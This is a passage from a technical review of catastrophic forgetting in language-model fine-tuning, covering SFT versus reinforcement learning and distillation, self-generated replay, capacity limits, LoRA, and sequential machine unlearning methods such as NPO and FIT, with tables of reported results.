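| Instructions | SFT, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge | SFT, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
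| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | SFT, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. The correlation is weak largely because the runs combine tasks with very different KL scales. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while SFT on general knowledge gave the Qwen model a KL divergence of only 3.0 with 14 points of forgetting. Within individual tasks, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two.

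Even those higher figures mostly reflect the contrast between GRPO and SFT. In four of the six cases where the two kinds of SFT can be compared, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence was therefore good for distinguishing GRPO from SFT, but poor for ranking the two kinds of SFT. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found both positive and negative correlations, though from only six runs per combination of model and task.

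### Why a model's own answers help

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the direction of the KL divergence each method minimises. SFT minimises the divergence from the target policy to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to any answer in the training data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the target. This mostly penalises answers that the model gives often but the target does not, so the model can concentrate on one group of good answers, or mode, and give little probability to others.

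Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tries to cover every mode, so it seems that it should preserve old ones better than reinforcement learning does, yet it forgets more. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, SFT did preserve more. By the time the curve had largely moved to the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70.

The result changed when the model had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that could move to the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first nearly intact. Supervised fine-tuning stretched the second curve, then took probability from the first to cover the new data, losing 0.12 of the overlap.

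*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves an extreme version of this. Let the model mix the correct old distribution $p_o$, with weight $\beta$, and the correct new distribution $p_n$. SFT on new data alone minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_n \,\|\, \beta p_o + (1-\beta)p_n\big),$$

which rises steadily with $\beta$ and is zero only at $\beta = 0$. The best solution therefore gives no weight to the old distribution, even though the model could represent it perfectly. A real language model can use the prompt to tell many tasks apart, so it need not trade one off against the other so directly.

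In the simulation, reinforcement learning lost its advantage as the new task moved further from the model's starting point, and then it also caused forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also tested possible explanations other than on-policy data in language models. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to GRPO, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little. Both results suggest that on-policy data is the reason for the low forgetting.

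### Supervised training on reinforcement-learning data

If the difference in forgetting comes from the training data, SFT should also cause less forgetting when its answers come from reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues saved a model's answers during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting models learned slightly less than models trained with GRPO and forgot only slightly more. In the small digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that SFT on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning could match that model on both the new and the old task.

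The small Llama model lost 34.6 points when it was trained on the initial model's own correct answers and the new task was general knowledge, even though such answers should be an ideal target by the formula for the closest perfect policy. Its KL divergence reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, so it had moved much further than the task required. Two passes over a fixed set of at most five answers per prompt may have taught it those particular answers instead of the whole distribution.

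Generating new answers at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. With this method, Qwen models matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. It also takes less compute than generating new answers at every step. A rival explanation is that on-policy answers contain few tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, and these experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

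### Small changes on the new task can still cause forgetting

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) directly compared how much a model's output changed on new and old material, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. They trained five Qwen models on maths with SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from several teachers, and measured forgetting on seven general tests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with divergences multiplied by 100.

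| Training | Change on maths | Change on general tests | Maths score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | +9.8 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.06 | 0.34 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | 7.08 | 1.94 | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| Distillation from the reinforcement-learning model | 4.22 | 0.47 | +6.2 | −0.2 |

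Reinforcement learning changed the model's output on maths, the new task, almost seven times as much as distillation from Qwen3-8B did, but only distillation caused forgetting. Across the five models, forgetting was more consistently associated with change on the general tests than with change on maths.

The teacher, Qwen3-8B, was an untuned base model with a slightly higher general score than the student, so the student did not simply copy a weaker teacher. Xu and colleagues suggest that the student learned the teacher's general behaviour along with its maths, and that this also changed its answers outside maths.

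The experiment also shows that on-policy data do not guarantee retention. A student that learned from the SFT model lost 2.7 points even though it generated all its own training answers. When the student was Qwen3-8B, it lost 4.1 points, more than the 2.8 points its SFT teacher lost.

### The size of updates and the depth of training

Forgetting also depends on which parts of a network can change. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) trained an image classifier with eight blocks of layers on sequences of five or ten tasks. They compared five methods for reducing forgetting when training only the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight.

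Training more blocks generally brought larger gradients and more forgetting, and strengthened the link between gradient size and forgetting. In one exception, training three blocks with the DER method caused more forgetting than training six, despite smaller gradients. Some of the increase in gradient size is unavoidable because the measure adds up contributions from every trainable weight.

The number of trainable blocks also affected which method looked best. On a dataset of clothing images, the average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the rankings at different depths was 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs of methods swapped places. On the dataset with the most stable rankings, it was 0.79, so about one pair in ten swapped. The best method when every layer is trainable therefore may not be the best when most layers are frozen.

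The experimental set-up may explain some of this. Iordache and colleagues did not adjust each method's settings to the number of trainable blocks. The network also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks had never been trained, unlike the frozen layers of a pretrained language model.

The size of a weight change is not a reliable guide to forgetting on its own, as the small digit network showed. The share of weights that appear to change can also mislead. Earlier work reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to rounding in a 16-bit number format. When they used 32-bit numbers, the trained models performed the same, and nearly all their weights had changed.

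### Sequences of three and four tasks

Most of this evidence comes from a single round of training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), from the same MIT group that had studied single rounds, trained one model on tool use, science and medical questions in turn. They used on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. As in O'Neill's experiments, only the teacher's prompt contains the new material, which here is a worked example.

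The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved to the next. On the tool task, the teacher answered every question correctly and stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). The method took about four times as long as SFT. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt, and it did worse than SFT on the science task when used on a model with 3 billion weights.

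A longer sequence gave the opposite result for a closely related method. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. With self-distillation from a fixed teacher, the maths score rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but fell back to 34% after the fourth. The tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher was instead moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly at first but finished above the original model in every category.

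Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the teacher adds. Among all policies with a given success rate, the one closest to the starting policy keeps the original proportions within the right answers and within the wrong ones, as P does in the earlier example. A teacher given one particular solution may favor its route or style, as Q favors B. They prove that the teacher's target has a larger KL divergence to the starting policy than the closest policy does, by an amount equal to the divergence from the target to the closest policy. In the example, the divergence to the starting policy is 2.01 from Q and 0.36 from P, and the difference of 1.65 is the divergence from Q to P.

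Weight drift only roughly predicted forgetting. GRPO drifted least and retained most, but the version that drifted furthest, which also trained on the teacher's reasoning, was not the one whose retention fell to near zero.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) varied the components of self-distillation separately in 1,200 single-task runs. Retention was almost the same whether the student or the teacher generated the training answers. Learning depended most on how fast the teacher followed the student, and the best speed varied with the task and model. That variation may help explain why the two sequence studies disagree, though they also used different tasks.

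Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget earlier skills. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports only modest forgetting over sequences of text and visual reasoning tasks, partly because later tasks helped with earlier ones on average. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) is less optimistic. It shows that a small KL divergence on an old task's own prompts limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. Keeping the divergence small is harder for long answers, because it adds up across tokens.

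### Distance as a warning sign over many updates

The KL divergence on new data is most useful for comparing training runs that start from the same model and teach the same task. If two such runs score equally, a developer has some reason to prefer the one with the lower divergence, especially if one used reinforcement learning and the other SFT. A fixed threshold for all tasks would not work, since the same divergence can occur with no forgetting or with severe forgetting.

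The measurement has a further problem over a series of updates because the new task keeps changing. If a developer measures the thirtieth update on the thirtieth task, the result does not show how updates 4 to 29 affected the third task, even if each of those updates looked small when measured on its own data.

Reinforcement learning favours policies close to the model at the start of the current update, but that model may already be far from the original. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. As in the linear models, many updates in the same direction can therefore take a model much further from the original than their separate divergences suggest, and *RL's Razor* does not rule this out.

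Over a long series of updates, a developer would get a better warning sign by comparing each new version's outputs with those of a fixed early version, on a fixed set of prompts that represent the old uses. The prompts need no correct answers, so they could cover many skills that have no test. The developer would still need occasional accuracy tests, since a change in output may be an improvement. The sequence studies support the general preference for reinforcement learning over SFT or careless self-distillation, but they cover only a few stages, and none shows that the curve from the digit network still holds after fifty updates.

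## Models with no spare capacity, and replay of their own text

Developers who want to use replay often no longer have the old data, but a language model can generate similar text because it was trained to imitate that data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether this self-generated text can replace the original data, and when a model forgets despite replaying it.

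Their simplest experiment taught a transformer with 2 million weights four tasks in turn: adding two three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Without replay, the model lost each earlier task as it learned the next. In a second run, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from the copy, and added them to the training data. The model then learned all four tasks without forgetting any, although the researchers had stored no examples.

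### The replay loss

With replay, the training loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}} .$$

The first is the ordinary prediction loss on the new data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. For $L_{\text{replay}}$, Marek and colleagues compared two choices. One is the KL divergence from the old model's predictions $p_0$ to the new model's predictions $p_\theta$. The other is the ordinary prediction loss on text $x$ sampled from the old model. Expanding the KL divergence shows how they are related:

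$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term doesn't contain the new weights, so training cannot change it. The second term is the ordinary loss on the old model's own text. So on average, both choices push the weights in the same direction.

The KL penalty and training on sampled text differ in how noisy their forces are. Suppose the old and new models both give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The KL gradient is zero because the models agree. With sampled text, the next token is "yes" nine times out of ten, and the force on the score for "yes" is then +0.1. When the token is "no", that force is −0.9. These forces cancel on average, but each step still changes a model that needed no correction.

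The method also worked on ordinary text. The researchers trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of maths text. The KL penalty reduced forgetting the most, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. Using the ordinary loss on replayed text was only slightly less effective.

### When a model is full

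Replay cannot help if the weights have no room for both the old and the new material. To show this, Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on various mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. No mixture produced a model that was good at both languages.

They then fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model that had trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget, learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and its English got worse whenever its Spanish improved. Changing $\lambda$ only moved it along this trade-off.

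A rough, purely illustrative calculation shows why the amount of training matters. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold 12 to 24 million bits. Suppose each token of text adds 0.01 bits worth storing. At 20 tokens per weight, the model trains on 120 million tokens and needs 1.2 million bits, which is 5% to 10% of its capacity. At 17,000 tokens per weight, it trains on about 100 billion tokens and would need about a billion bits, 42 to 83 times its capacity. Real text repeats itself, so the storage needed grows more slowly than this, but a small model can still fill up.

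Further experiments are consistent with the capacity explanation. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach a set level of Spanish within 100 passes through the data. However, the researchers used model size and pretraining loss as stand-ins for capacity instead of measuring the stored information. Long pretraining could also make a model harder to fine-tune for other reasons. The failure on mixed text is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the order of training. This failure also differs from the unavoidable loss that occurs when tasks contradict each other, because a larger model could learn both languages.

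Some small models on the market have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit may affect real products. But even a full model needs to lose only about as much information as it learns. An 8-billion-weight model can hold 16 to 32 billion bits. If a new fact took 100 bits, 10,000 facts would need a million bits, less than 0.01% of the total. Lack of capacity therefore probably explains little of the damage in the experiments with edited or invented facts. In Marek and colleagues' own comparison of model sizes on maths text, replay also reduced forgetting far more than extra size did.

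### Learning rates

The learning rate $\eta$ also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-weight models at different rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different rates until all had the same loss on Spanish. The models forgot least when the pretraining rate was high and the fine-tuning rate was low, both with and without replay.

Earlier work had found that high learning rates in pretraining lead to flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights move away. In the quadratic formula for forgetting, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top \bar H\,\Delta$, a flatter minimum means a smaller $\bar H$, so the same weight change $\Delta$ causes less forgetting.

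Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduces forgetting only up to a point. Once the steps are small enough, training follows nearly the same path to the same result at any lower rate. Halving the rate then doubles the number of steps, and so the computing, without reducing forgetting further. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes.

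### Replay for models that follow instructions

Most of these models were tiny, and the samples they generated began with a marker for the kind of text to produce. Most public models, however, are assistants built to respond to a user's message. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and it produced passages resembling web pages, such as the title of a medical trial, an account of the Cinderella story and some Python code.

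They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to text from Llama or to the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay.

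The ordinary loss is lowest when a model's predictions match the distribution the text came from. Training Llama on its own text therefore tends to keep its predictions the same, while training it on OLMo's data moves them towards a different distribution. The KL penalty only compares the old and new predictions on the text, so it discourages changes regardless of who wrote the text.

The three tests were all multiple-choice, and such tests can miss changes in how a model writes. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) looked for these changes after teaching three assistants, each with about 4 billion weights, new facts from biomedical articles and from engineering documents. Plain fine-tuning on short answers cut the typical reply to a general instruction from 190 words to 20. Accuracy fell by 45 points on IFEval, the instruction-following test, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, scored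 in the usual way from the answer letters' probabilities.

The table compares several kinds of replay by their gain on new facts, in percentage points, and their average decline over five general tests.

| Replayed text | Loss on that text | New facts | Decline | Reply length, share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | 28.1 | 11% |
| The new training answers | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 | 19% |
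| Samples from a bare start token | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 | 62% |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Ordinary | 15.7 | 7.5 | 74% |
| The model's own answers to them | Ordinary | 15.0 | 3.1 | 82% |
| The model's own answers to them | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 | 85% |

Replaying samples generated from a bare start token removed about two-thirds of the decline, and replaying the model's own answers to instructions removed over 90%. The bare token probably did less well because it produces web-like text, which provides little training in how an assistant should answer requests. The dataset's answers did respond to instructions, but their style differed from the model's, so training on them changed the model too.

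Shi and colleagues used Marek and colleagues' sampling method but chose their own training settings, so they did not test the original method in full. Their instructions also covered the same kinds of skill as their tests, including maths and code. Replay may protect other skills less well.

### LoRA and forgetting

Marek and colleagues also tried LoRA on the maths text, where it learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Earlier, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA forgot less. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or maths, using the best learning rate for each method. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the LoRA model solved 22.4%. But on three general tests, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5%, compared with 61.7% for the LoRA model.

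Biderman and colleagues also compared how much LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot for a given amount learned. LoRA had the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning had the better one for maths. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, LoRA gained 5.1 points on new facts and lost 13.7 points on general tests, or 2.7 points lost for each point gained. Full fine-tuning lost 1.8 points for each point gained.

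The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate, $10^{-5}$, for every method, whereas Shi and colleagues gave LoRA ten times the rate they used for full fine-tuning. Too low a rate could explain why LoRA learned little, but not why it forgot more. The result shows that LoRA does not guarantee less forgetting, but it is not a fair test of LoRA at its best settings.

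Too high a learning rate can also increase forgetting. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both learned a task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. They traced the forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions, which are strong directions in the new weight matrix that are nearly perpendicular to every direction in which the original matrix acted. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, cutting the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%.

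Intruder dimensions can accumulate over a sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models forgot it faster as they trained on later tasks, and the lowest-rank models forgot it fastest. Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that lower-rank models forgot less after a single update.

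Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks covering birds, land use, scenery and sports. In the smaller classifier, average forgetting was 14.9 points with LoRA and 7.4 with full fine-tuning. In the larger one, it was 2.3 with LoRA and 6.9 with full fine-tuning. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that tasks interfere because a low rank forces them to share a few directions.

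LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it moves along them or whether old inputs overlap with them. In the linear model, forgetting depends on both, which may be why the results vary with the learning rate, the rank, the model and the number of updates.

### Copies of copies

In the experiment with four small tasks, the addition examples replayed during the last task came from a model that had already been trained on generated addition examples. This repeated copying did no visible harm over three rounds. But those tasks have short, exact answers, and most of Marek and colleagues' other experiments add only one new task, so the results don't show what repeated copying would do to ordinary text over fifty updates.

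The KL penalty keeps each model close to its predecessor, not to the original, so small differences can accumulate.

Sampling can also miss rare subjects. Suppose that a subject appears in one in 10,000 of the texts a model writes, and that a developer samples 10,000 texts before each update. The chance that none of them covers the subject is $(1 - 0.0001)^{10000} \approx 37\%$. The chance that the subject appears in the samples for all of ten updates is only about 1%, even if the model keeps writing about it at the same rate. If an update without samples on the subject makes the model write about it less, later samples will miss it more often, while a stored example would remain available.

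Results with image generators are mixed. In *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023), errors built up when each model trained on its predecessor's pictures, which became smooth and lost detail. In *t-DGR* (2024), which trained agents on a series of control tasks, the quality of the replayed data dropped at two points but recovered at the next task, and the agents still performed well. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) found that visibly degraded images of digits still helped prevent forgetting. It suggests that distillation made the method less sensitive to bad samples, because the old model's predictions on a poor image could still be useful.

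If a model has learned a task badly, its samples of that task will also be bad, and replay can pass the error on. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) describes this problem in models trained across many separate computers.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from repeatedly training a model on its own output, which is harsher than using that output to support other training. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that reusing the same random numbers for every request and generation can greatly speed up the damage, and the models soon repeated a few phrases. When each request had its own random numbers but every generation reused them, one phrase still opened 46% of a model's samples after three generations. With fresh random numbers throughout, most models drifted slowly, but three became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. A developer who checks replay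 text only for variety could miss this.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also reports decline when a model repeatedly trained on its own rewrites of source passages, and the rewrites grew shorter over time. It suggests including the original passages as an anchor. Where no original text exists, a developer could sample from the first model once and keep those samples for every later update. Shi and colleagues did this for a single update, and reused the same answers for both subjects. After each later update, the developer could add samples of whatever that update taught. The examples of each skill would then come from the version that had just learned it, rather than from a later version trained on earlier samples.

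### Stored examples and when to replay them

Replaying fixed examples has a different problem, which is that each example gets less training as the collection grows. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model six sets of 500 facts in turn and gave half of each later update to sentences from earlier sets. The first set kept 84.8% of its original recall after five more updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. But each old sentence appeared about twelve times during the second update and only about twice during the sixth. Average recall over all six sets ended at 31.0%, compared with 12.6% without replay and 61.2% when the model learned all 3,000 facts together.

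Much less replay can be enough when the old skill needs only occasional practice. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a reasoning model trained many times on the same solutions lost 13.1 points more during later instruction training than a model trained on its solutions once. Filling 6.25% of each batch with old training texts cut this excess to 1.1 points.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, try to choose which stored examples to replay and when. Their method borrows from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on human memory, which found that people forget more slowly after each review. Every example gets a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and falls at each training step:

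$$m_{t+1} = m_t \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha + \gamma\,\phi(\ell_t)}{S_t}\right).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the model's loss on the example, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are settings, and $\phi$ is an increasing function, so difficult examples fade faster. A higher stability $S$ slows the decline. If the numerator is 0.1, ten steps reduce $m$ to 0.37 when $S = 1$ but only to 0.61 when $S = 2$. Replaying an example resets $m$ to 1 and raises $S$. Weaker examples are more likely to be replayed, and the gaps between replay sessions widen, for instance from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 15.

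Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on eleven tasks in turn. The mean score was 67.3 without replay, 70.6 with replay at fixed intervals and 75.0 with MSSR. MSSR's largest gain over fixed replay was on a set of school science questions, from 43.2% to 56.9%. MSSR took 5% more time than fixed replay. On a sequence of three tasks, it beat fixed replay by 1.4 to 1.7 points across three models.

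It is less clear how much the widening gaps contribute. The paper reports this comparison in two tables, and widening gaps came out ahead in both, but the accuracy for fixed gaps was 84.6% in one and 76.1% in the other. The quantity $m$ is also used to choose examples and doesn't measure what the model remembers. In O'Neill's experiments, forgetting depended mainly on the later updates, so a later update could still damage an old and apparently stable fact. Because MSSR makes no extra passes over its stored examples, the formula reflects such damage only when the example next comes up.

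### Adding weights during "sleep"

Adding new weights can solve a lack of capacity, which replay alone cannot do. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines new weights with replay. The model takes in new material while "awake" and then, during "sleep", trains mostly on text it generates itself. Google Research announced the method to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* in October 2026.

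The model's layers form blocks that change at different speeds. Before a fast block changes, the program computes the update without applying it and adds a small low-rank set of weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. It then trains only the expert, so that the model with the update and the expert (the student) reproduces the predictions and continuations of the model before the update (the teacher). Finally, the program applies the update and clears the experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, so that they can be reused.

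In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes synthetic training texts, separate copies of it train on them, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for the texts that improved a copy.

In one test, models learned to translate two languages absent from their pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that used only the material in its prompt did much worse after being given both languages in sequence. With three levels of consolidation, the model nearly matched its scores from learning each language separately. In another test on facts from 200 passages, the model trained with the full method answered 46.2% of questions correctly, compared with 36.2% without dreaming and 31.9% before any training.

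These tests don't establish how much the extra weights protect old knowledge. When Behrouz and colleagues removed the expansion, scores fell by only 1.0 to 1.2 points on three maths contests, which measure reasoning rather than retention. A sequence of two languages is also very short. Each teacher is the model from just before the current update, so errors could pass from one sleep to the next, as in other self-generated replay. The researchers suggest including the spare weights from the start and switching them on when needed. That is easier to program, but the reserve is finite, and the slowest block has no slower one to pass its contents to.

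## Repeated requests to delete knowledge

Machine unlearning deliberately causes forgetting, which is usually an unwanted side effect of training. A developer trains a model to lose some material, such as a person's address or the text of a novel, while keeping everything else. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the deleted material. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, and retraining a large model from scratch for every request would cost too much.

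Deletion requests keep arriving for as long as a model is in use, so unlearning is also a form of sequential fine-tuning. According to *ICCU* (2026), a new deletion should not undo earlier ones or reduce the model's general ability, and the order of the requests should not matter.

### Two objectives in one loss

Let $L_F$ be the ordinary prediction loss on the material to forget, and $L_R$ the loss on a sample of the material to retain. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises $L_F$ by moving the weights along its gradient instead of against it. Developers often add a retain term, so that training minimises

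$$L = -L_F + \lambda L_R .$$

With $g_F$ and $g_R$ for the gradients of $L_F$ and $L_R$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the two losses by about

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\big(\langle g_R, g_F\rangle - \lambda\|g_R\|^2\big), \qquad \Delta L_F \approx \eta\big(\|g_F\|^2 - \lambda\langle g_R, g_F\rangle\big).$$

The same inner product appears in both, and it is often positive for related facts. When it is positive, gradient ascent damages the retained material and the retain term slows the deletion.

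Suppose a developer deletes the fact that a novelist lives in Lisbon. Each training step lowers the score of "Lisbon" as an answer to the question of where the novelist lives. It may also lower the score of "Lisbon" for similar questions, such as where another novelist lives or what the capital of Portugal is.

The retain term only partly protects such knowledge. Like replay in the stability gap, it has little effect until some damage has occurred. It also does not directly protect facts outside the sample.

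### Why gradient ascent does not stop by itself

In ordinary training, the gradient pushes the correct token's score up with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same strength, so the push is weak while the model still gives the correct token a high probability and strongest once that probability is near zero.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, identify this as a main reason why models collapse under gradient ascent. In a simple classifier, they proved that the distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their alternative, NPO, multiplies the gradient for each answer by

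$$W = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta},$$

where $p$ is now the probability of the whole answer, $p_0$ is its probability under a reference model, and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. In the same classifier, the distance then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

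Losses still add up over several requests with NPO. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used NPO with a retain term to delete knowledge of invented authors from the language model Phi-1.5, in five requests of four authors each. A combined score for the model's remaining abilities fell from 0.52 to 0.48 after the first request and to 0.18 after the fifth. The last request alone lowered the score by 0.12, three times as much as the first.

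One reason is that deleting knowledge of some authors also made the model partly forget authors who were due to be deleted later. Deleting those authors at full strength then removes more than necessary. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues instead deleted each group from a fresh copy of the original model, to a similar degree, the model's other abilities suffered less.

### Collapse after about 25 requests

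Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer sequences. With gradient ascent, a single deletion had little effect on Llama-3-8B's accuracy on retained material. Over 100 sequential requests, accuracy on both retained and deleted material fell rapidly after only 25. The paper's first version, from January 2026, showed the same pattern in Yi-6B. A test after one update would not have revealed this decline, as with fact editing, where models declined slowly before they broke.

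Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to overlap between requests. Texts that people want deleted often share words and phrases, so their gradients partly align. Repeated deletion then pushes the probabilities of common words towards zero, along with those of the private details. The researchers try to limit this with a three-step method called FIT.

First, FIT filters out repeated content. It splits each request into chunks and compares them with earlier requests, using an embedding model that turns text with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. If a chunk closely resembles an earlier one, FIT calculates the language model's loss on the request with and without that chunk, and skips the chunk only if the difference is small. The second check is needed because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but contain different personal data.

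Next, FIT gives the request an importance score, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input embeddings $E$:

$$\text{IMP} = \|\nabla_E L\|_2 .$$

A high score means that the loss is sensitive to small changes in the input, which the researchers treat as a sign that an aggressive update would be risky. FIT uses an aggressive method for low scores, training the model on random labels. It uses NPO for medium scores, and for high scores it adds a KL penalty that keeps predictions on retained data stable.

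Finally, FIT switches off one layer at a time and records how much the loss on the request changes. It updates only the quarter of the layers that changed the loss most.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o write 600 texts with invented personal details, stand-ins for copyrighted works, and harmful content such as rumours. They fine-tuned a model on all 600, then deleted 300 of them one at a time. A reference model trained only on the other 300. For the deleted texts, they combined answer probability, word overlap and accuracy into one score $F$, and compared it with the reference model's score $F^*$:

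$$\text{Forget Degree} = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - |F/F^* - 1|\big).$$

Retain Utility is the same measure for the retained texts. A value of 1 means the model scores the same as the reference. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Forget Degree, 60 requests | Retain Utility, 60 requests | Forget Degree, 300 requests | Retain Utility, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
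| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.63 | – |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% |

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method, ALKN, steers different deletion requests towards different weights. O³ puts all deletions into a LoRA adapter and applies the adapter when a detector classifies a question as being about deleted material.

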